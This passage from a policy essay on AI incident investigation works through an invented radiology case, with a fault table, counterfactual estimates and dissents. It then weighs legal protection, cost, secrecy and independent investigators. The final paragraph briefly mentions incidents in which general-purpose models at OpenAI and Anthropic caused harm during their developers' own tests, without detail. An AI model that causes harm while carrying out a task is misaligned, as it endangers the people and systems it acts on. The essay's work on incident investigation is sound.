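A better record would put every organization's account under one case number. Each organization would supply evidence about its own product, and an investigator would make the causal judgements. The example below shows such a record for the hospital case. All its details and figures are invented.

| When | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **14 months before the scan** | The hospital connects the model to the viewing software | Installation report |
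| **Day of the scan, 08:00** | The doctor's shift begins | Roster |
| **18:02** | Version 3.1 of the model reports "no finding" with 54 per cent confidence | Model log |
| **18:05:10** | The doctor opens the scan; the screen shows "no finding" but no confidence figure | Viewer log and saved screen layout |
| **18:05:31** | The doctor signs off the scan without opening the menu | Viewer log |
| **3 months later** | The developer replaces version 3.1 and keeps a copy | Release record |
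| **8 months later** | Another doctor finds the tumour, which has spread | Patient record |
| **The next day** | The hospital alerts the authority and both companies, and all three organizations preserve their logs | Case file |

The investigator then has to estimate what would have happened without each fault. The earlier example assumed which faults were necessary, but here the investigator tests this by giving the scan, among many others, to four groups of 20 doctors. The first group works under the original conditions, ten hours into a shift. Each of the other groups works with one fault corrected.

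If *M* doctors miss the tumour under the original conditions and *m* miss it with one fault corrected, the chance that the correction would have prevented the original miss is (*M* − *m*)/*M*. This assumes that correcting a fault never makes a doctor miss a tumour they would otherwise have found.

| Conditions | Doctors who miss the tumour | Chance that the correction would have prevented the miss |
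|---|---|---|
| **As on the day** | 15 of 20 | |
| **The model flags the tumour** | 1 of 20 | 14/15, or 93 per cent |
| **The screen shows the confidence figure** | 5 of 20 | 10/15, or 67 per cent |
| **The doctor is rested** | 12 of 20 | 3/15, or 20 per cent |

The record lists these results, with one entry for each fault. The last column rates the quality of the evidence, which is separate from the size of the effect.

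| Fault | Owner | Evidence | But-for test: would correcting it have prevented the miss? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. The model missed the tumour** | Developer | The saved version gives the same result on the same scan | Very likely (93 per cent) | High |
| **2. The viewer hid the confidence figure** | Viewing company | Saved screen layout and design files | Probably (67 per cent) | Medium, because the groups were small |
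| **3. Nobody tested how the viewer showed doubtful results** | Hospital, which connected the two products | No such test in any organization's files | Unknown; a test would have helped only if someone had acted on it | Low |
| **4. The doctor was ten hours into a shift, with forty scans waiting** | Hospital managers | Roster and queue log | Probably not (20 per cent) | Low, because the experiment had no queue |
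| **5. The doctor signed off after 21 seconds** | Doctor | Viewer log | Very likely; 18 of 20 specialists who searched the scan carefully found the tumour | Medium, because the specialists knew there might be something to find |

The long shift falls well short of the Australian threshold of about 66 per cent for a contributing factor. The hidden figure only just passes it, and a few different answers in the experiment would have put it below the threshold.

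The patient's injury is the spread of the tumour, so the calculation needs one more step. Suppose specialists estimate an 80 per cent chance that treatment eight months earlier would have prevented the spread. If the two questions are independent, the chance that the hidden figure made the difference to the patient is 0.67 × 0.8, or about 53 per cent. The chance is about 75 per cent for the model's error and 16 per cent for the shift. The hidden figure would then barely meet the civil standard of proof. It would still be a contributing factor under the Australian definition, which lets investigators test each link in the chain separately. The record should therefore state which outcome each percentage refers to.

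Dissents belong beside the entries they dispute, with the investigator's reply. The viewing company might object to entry 2 because the developer's specification marked the confidence figure as optional. The investigator could add the specification to the evidence but still list the company as the entry's owner, since it chose to put the figure in a menu. The developer might object to entry 1 because its instructions tell doctors to check the figure. The investigator could answer with the viewer's logs if they showed that doctors opened the menu on only 2 per cent of scans. The doctor might object that nobody in the experiment had forty scans waiting, which is correct and is why entry 4 has a low confidence rating.

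| Unresolved fact | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| **Would earlier treatment have stopped the spread?** | An independent estimate of the tumour's growth from both scans |
| **Did the model learn from too few small tumours?** | The developer's training records, which it has so far withheld as a trade secret |
| **Did the same faults affect other patients?** | A second reading of every scan that version 3.1 cleared with less than 60 per cent confidence |

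The last of these should not wait for the rest of the inquiry, because other patients may have tumours that doctors can still treat.

### Objections to detailed reports

Company lawyers would strongly object to this record because the patient's lawyer could use it to show which faults probably caused the injury, with a percentage for each. One of those percentages is just above the threshold for winning a civil case. A company that expected to see such figures in court would say as little as possible.

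A promise that reporting is not an admission, like the one in the EU code, helps only a little, because a claimant can still use the facts in the report. Congress went further by barring the NTSB's reports from damages suits. A narrower rule would suit AI incidents. Courts could exclude the report's causal estimates and dissents but let both sides use the original logs and saved models. The claimant would lose a helpful analysis but could commission another from the same evidence. An organization that knowingly left facts out of its report, as Cruise did, should lose the protection.

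Aviation also protects people who report mistakes before anyone is hurt. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics. The FAA generally does not punish an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime. A similar scheme could encourage radiologists to report that they never open the menu.

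The objection about cost is partly right. The experiment in the hospital case needs 80 doctors and the 20 specialists, and no regulator could demand that for every missed tumour. When a full report would delay the repair, Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and the details after the event is over. They suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters. The timeline and the list of faults take fairly little work because they come mostly from existing logs. An authority could reserve experiments for cases in which the answer would change a repair or affect many other patients.

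Trade secrets are less of an obstacle than companies tend to suggest. The record needs the result of running the saved model on one scan, which does not reveal the model's weights. Regulators can also keep sensitive material confidential, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. Secrecy between the companies is a harder problem, because the viewing company cannot challenge entry 1 without information that the developer may not want a business partner to see. A neutral expert could examine that information for both. Secrecy can also go too far, and Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that stop agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, even when the federal government may need it.

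The most serious objection is that a long list of causes lets everyone avoid blame. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands", in which it is hard to hold any one official responsible for a decision because many contributed to it. The hospital record has five entries, so the owner of each can blame the other four.

Giving each entry a single owner, a repair and a deadline would prevent some of this, because the viewing company would have to move the confidence figure whatever the developer did. Entry 3 therefore names only the hospital, although both companies could have run the same test. But like Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, the record does not distinguish an honest mistake from recklessness unless someone adds evidence of what the owner knew. Courts and regulators would still have to judge conduct, and the record should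 not replace that judgment.

### An independent investigator

All of this depends on someone other than the companies making the causal judgements. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers because nobody can list in advance everything a reporting form should cover. Without such powers, even a capable investigator like METR has to negotiate access with the company it is investigating.

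The United States has tried something similar for cybersecurity with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 and brought officials and industry experts together to study major intrusions. In 2024 it published a harsh report on how Microsoft's failures had let hackers into government email accounts. The report is good evidence that such a board can criticize a powerful company in useful detail. But the board could not compel anyone to testify, some of its members worked for companies in the same industry, and the government dismissed all the board's members in January 2025 while they were investigating another hack. An AI board would need its powers and its members' terms set in law.

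Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Their purpose does not include establishing blame or liability. They could examine a crash like Cruise's without relying on the company's own account.

The EU's AI Office is getting strong powers over some AI systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model. Under a 2026 regulation, it can order access to a system, require a company to keep data, inspect premises and appoint outside experts. But it also imposes fines, so engineers have good reason to be guarded with it. The NTSB cannot fine anyone, which is part of why companies cooperate with it.

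Existing agencies can investigate some AI incidents. In the hospital case, a medical-device regulator already understands radiology and would mostly need staff who can test a model. The NTSB showed in Tempe that it could analyse a driving system's software. The case for a new investigator is much stronger for incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, where a general-purpose model caused harm during a developer's own test and no existing safety agency was responsible for finding out why.
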